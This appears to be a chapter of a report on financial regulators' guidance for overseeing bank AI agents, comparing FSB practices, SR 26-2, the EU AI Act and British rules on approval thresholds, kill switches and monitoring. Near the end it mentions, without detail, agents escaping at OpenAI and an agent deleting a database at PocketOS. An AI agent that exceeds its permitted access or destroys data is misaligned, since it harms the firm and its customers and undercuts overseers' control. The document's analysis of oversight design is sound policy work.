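Financial regulators have mostly issued guidance that describes kinds of control and leaves firms to set the stages, limits and kill criteria. They rarely decide, for example, when a bank may move its refund agent from 1% of requests to 10%. The FSB's guidance is among the most detailed on agents, but it is not binding.

### The FSB's sound practices

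The FSB's June draft sets out 12 practices. Four concern the whole firm, including the board's role and how the firm records its AI risks. The other eight deal with individual AI systems, from the first risk assessment to managing suppliers. The FSB calls the list a menu. A large bank using AI in a critical function may need stricter versions of the practices, while a small firm may need only some of them.

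The practice on human oversight lists six common forms, which for the refund agent might look like this:

| Form of oversight | Version for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A clerk approves every refund |
| AI-in-the-loop | A second AI system watches the refunds and alerts clerks |
| Human-on-the-loop | Clerks step in now and then, or when the agent's confidence is low |
| Human-in-command | Managers decide which tools, amounts and kinds of case the agent may handle |
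| Kill switch | Staff halt the agent or hand its work back to clerks by degrees |
| Contestability | A customer asks a person to reconsider a refusal |

The Asian Banker reads the draft as favouring human-in-command for agents. A bank would still have to combine several forms of oversight, because limits set by managers don't help a customer whose valid claim the agent has refused. Only contestability gives that customer a way to get the decision changed.

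The Asian Banker also describes a case study in which people approve every rule before it goes into use. This can take much less staff time than approving every decision. If the refund agent worked from 40 written rules and a clerk spent two hours on each, the one-time review would take ten clerk-days, while approving every refund takes 208 clerks every day. But approving a rule doesn't show whether the agent applies it correctly.

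The draft asks firms to define triggers for moving between forms of oversight. For example, the bank might let the agent pay refunds below $200 without approval as long as clerks overturn fewer than 1% of the decisions they re-examine each week. Above 1%, a clerk would have to approve each refund over $50, which would require about 91 clerks at short notice. Above 3%, the kill criterion, the bank would withdraw the agent.

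Firms should also limit an agent's contact with outside systems and data until they are confident it can use them safely. This stages the rollout by connection instead of by volume. The refund agent might at first reach only the card system, then bank transfers, and later customers' addresses. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would justify each new connection. It recommends giving every agent its own identifier and watching which tools and records it uses, because an agent that reads more customer records than its task requires may be acting outside its job.

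For payments, the draft combines the approval thresholds and restricted access described earlier with a record of every transaction. It does not specify the value above which one or two people must approve a payment.

To deal with reviewers who approve too easily, the draft suggests that firms reward staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, assign monitoring to people who didn't build the system, and investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals without changes. With a good agent, though, even careful clerks approve almost everything, so the bank would also need to plant errors in the agent's proposals to find the careless ones.

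The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT, the revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The practices are still voluntary. The Express Tribune reports that the final text calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that require an agent to seek a person's approval. The FSB attributed the stronger text to comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls.

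The pre-action check should decide when such a trigger has been met. If the agent decides, it could misread a $480 refund as $48 and fail to ask.

The FSB did not write the practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models, although some of the practices would help. Orrick (2026), a law firm, made this point about the draft. The practices are voluntary, but *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, predicts that they will influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own controls with them. If a supervisor asks why a bank has left out a practice, the bank may find it easier to adopt the practice than to explain the omission.

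### National rules

In April 2026 American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. Under the old guidance, regulators expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people who had not built a model challenge it, and compare its predictions with what happened. SR 26-2 does not cover generative and agentic AI. It may therefore apply to a bank's statistical model for scoring fraud but not to the agent that acts on the score.

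Certavixx Technologies warns in its *Response to Consultation* on the FSB draft that a bank could have nobody responsible for everything an agent has authority to do, because risk, security, data and supplier teams might each look after only one component. A simple remedy is to name a senior manager for each agent, as Britain's regime would suggest.

Despite the exclusion, American banks must still follow consumer law. A customer generally has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an error in an electronic payment from a bank account. The bank then usually has ten business days to investigate, or 45 calendar days if it credits the customer in the meantime. If statements are monthly, customers could therefore report some of a canary release's mistakes about three months after the agent made them.

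Foveal Risk Advisory told the FSB that the draft treats human oversight as an internal matter and does not address customers' payment rights when an agent acts. Contestability gives customers a way to appeal, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment that nobody authorised.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Overseers must be able to override or disregard the system's output, halt it with the stop button or similar procedure that Gardhouse and colleagues criticised, and recognise their own tendency to trust it too much. Under Article 26, a firm that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the firm has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental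 rights, it must suspend the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. This duty is the closest the Act comes to a kill criterion, but the firm must still decide what counts as a reason.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Even then, they may not apply to the refund agent. In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that judge people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. It probably doesn't cover deciding card refunds. It probably doesn't cover moving the bank's own money between accounts either, however large the sums, because the listed uses are ones that affect individuals.

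In Britain, the FCA applies existing duties to agents instead of writing separate rules for them. It published the Mills Review in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed in October with examples of good and poor practice. Some come from AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms test AI systems with the regulator's support as they prepare to deploy them. The FCA can learn more by working with firms during a trial than by reading their policies. But the firms that volunteer probably have better controls than average, so their results may make the industry look better than it is.

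In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that include generative AI and agents, which the American regulators excluded. A firm would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, then match its controls to the rating.

For the refund agent, the main American, European and international texts compare as follows:

| Text | Legal force | Covers the refund agent? | On stopping |
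|---|---|---|---|
| FSB practices | Voluntary | Yes | A kill switch is one of six forms of oversight |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance | No | Nothing for agents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, from December 2027 | Probably not | A stop button or similar procedure |
| Britain's Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | Rules in force | Yes | No particular mechanism |

None of them sets the amount above which a person must approve a payment, or how quickly an agent must stop. The trading rules also leave most numbers to firms, but they require particular checks, and the refund bank has no equivalent obligation.

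### The dispute over prescriptive rules

The FSB (2026) took comments on its draft from 10 June to 22 July. The respondents included bankers' and insurers' associations, AI standards groups, technology companies and at least one private individual. They disagreed about how prescriptive the practices should be.

GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other firms in global financial markets, broadly supported the draft and wanted it to stay flexible. It asked the FSB to present case studies and named security frameworks only as examples, so that supervisors would not turn them into requirements. It also objected to any wording that might require human oversight of every use of AI. It argued that for lower-risk uses, automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent tests may work as well as manual review and be easier to sustain.

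The experiments on reviewers give this argument some support. If Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of dangerous commands, requiring a person to approve everything would add little safety. The argument is weaker for wrongful refusals. A bank might in good faith class these as low-risk because each one is small, then leave them to automated monitoring that measures only payments and so would miss them.

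GFMA also worries that countries will write conflicting requirements. It says that each large AI company offers its own safety controls and logs, so a bank that uses several models may have to build its monitoring several times. Putting the main checks in the bank's own payment system would avoid much of that work, because a $500 cap there applies to refunds proposed by any model.

Certavixx Technologies would make the rules firmer and set controls by the authority a firm has delegated to the system, the harm it could do, whether the firm can reverse its actions, how many other systems it connects to, and how fast an error would spread. It would not base the rules on the type of technology, and gives the example of one AI model with three jobs: drafting research summaries for staff, recommending credit decisions to an underwriter, and executing payments for a treasury department. A rule for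 "agentic AI" could be too strict for the first and too loose for the third. Firms would also be tempted to call an agent a "copilot" or a "workflow tool" to escape the label.

The table below applies the idea to the three jobs. It assumes that the treasury agent can make ten payments an hour of up to $5 million each and that staff need 70 minutes to notice a fault and halt the agent.

| Job | Most it could pay out before a stop | Can the bank undo the harm? | Suitable controls |
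|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting research summaries | Nothing | Usually, by correcting the summary | Spot checks |
| Recommending credit decisions | Nothing on its own | Partly, since a refused applicant may have lost a house purchase | An underwriter's own judgement, and audits of refusals |
| Executing treasury payments | About $58 million | Rarely, once payments have settled | Two approvers, a limit on the total and a tested stop |

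The EU's categories rank these systems differently. The AI Act classes a system that recommends credit decisions as high-risk and requires a way to stop it, but has no such requirement for the treasury agent. Each approach captures something the other could miss. Ranking systems by the money they could lose would put the credit system near the bottom, even though a biased one could harm thousands of people, so it is important that Certavixx includes potential harm.

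It disagrees most sharply with GFMA about minimum requirements. It argues that a menu of practices lets a firm claim that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. It recommends that the FSB name faults that nothing else can offset: unrestricted access to customers' funds, unlimited tool use, no tamper-proof record, and an untested emergency stop. These requirements don't need universal numerical thresholds, which addresses part of the industry's concern, and a small bank could test its emergency stop in an afternoon.

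But the first two are easy to satisfy on paper, since even a cap of $1 billion a day is technically a restriction. A supervisor could prevent this by requiring a method instead of a number. Each firm would use response times from its own drills to calculate the most its agent could lose before being stopped, and a senior manager would sign the result. A common dollar limit would be much cruder. A $200 approval threshold sends 710 refunds a day to the refund bank's clerks, but the same threshold would send every treasury payment for approval and almost no payments at a firm that handles bus fares.

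Certavixx also wants reassessment to follow events, such as a new model, a new tool or an incident at a shared supplier, rather than a fixed schedule. A bank can do this for a supplier's updates only if it is notified of them. GFMA points out that banks may lack the bargaining power to get the contract terms they want from AI companies, and that suppliers hold information their customers cannot get.

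The FSB draft suggests compensating with extra testing, closer oversight, or use only in low-risk work at first, and not using the product if none of these is enough. A bank could also rerun the same 200 old refund requests every night and investigate if the answers change. This would detect a large change in the model but could easily miss a rare new fault.

The final text keeps the practices voluntary and proportionate, as GFMA wanted, and ties the requirement for human approval to risk. Its stronger provisions on agents go in the direction Certavixx favoured.

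### What firms do

The FSB draft, which draws on surveys and meetings with industry, describes banks as quickly adopting AI for fraud detection, document handling and internal controls. They are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions that affect customers. Insurers increasingly use AI to handle claims, and payment companies increasingly use it to check new customers' identities. These descriptions cover AI in general, much of which is conventional machine learning that cannot act through software tools.

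In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, three quarters of the nearly 120 firms that responded were already using AI. They reported that 55% of their uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of today's agents, and the 2% figure counts each use once, whatever its size. A bank with 50 uses of AI, one of them fully autonomous, would report 2% even if that one system settled 20,000 refunds a day.

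A survey's sponsor also affects its results. The Bank and the FCA had no product to sell, but firms have good reason to describe their controls favourably to their own supervisor. A company that sells compliance software, by contrast, benefits if its survey makes banks appear unprepared.

One FSB case study describes how several internationally active banks put suppliers' AI through the same checks as their own. They ask suppliers for standard disclosures and read release notes to catch new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. Their contracts cover notice of changes. When a supplier won't disclose enough, the banks may run more tests or ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. An indemnity might repay the refund bank for $58,000 of duplicate payments, but it wouldn't help a customer whose address the agent had disclosed.

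The American banks that restricted their agents after the OpenAI escapes should narrow credentials before limiting how long an agent may run. A time limit would stop an agent caught in a loop, but not one that deletes a database in seconds, as happened at PocketOS.

### What firms' own reports leave out

Suppose 100 banks answer the survey question "Do you have a kill switch for AI?" and 70 say no. If 50 of those 70 run no agents, they have little to switch off. The other 50 banks run agents, and 20 of them lack a switch, so the rate among banks with agents is 40%, not 70%. Readers can make this correction only if the survey reports the two groups separately.

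A "yes" is just as hard to interpret, because firms may be describing very different controls. One bank may have a tested block in its payment system, another a supplier's off switch that does not stop payments already queued, and a third only a paragraph in a policy document. The person answering may work in compliance and never have seen the control. Knight Capital could truthfully have reported a $2 million limit on the account where its losses built up, even though the limit did not prevent them.

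In its *Response to Consultation* to the FSB, EthicAI says its assessors observe a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. EthicAI sells such assessments, so it has an interest in the finding, but the accidents at trading firms also suggest such a gap.

Certavixx complains that the FSB draft's case studies are all success stories and that none shows a kill switch in use, even in a test. The first claim is slightly overstated, because one describes a bank that kept its older trading model after poor test results. But that bank found the problem before launch, so it didn't have to shut anything down.

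A more useful survey would cover when the firm last stopped an agent doing real work, how long the agent kept acting after the order, and how many of its actions took effect in that time. It would also include who ran the test and whether the firm could produce the log. A bank that has never tried to stop an agent would have to leave those answers blank. Supervisors are better placed than survey companies to ask these questions, because they can demand the log or attend the next drill and time it themselves.
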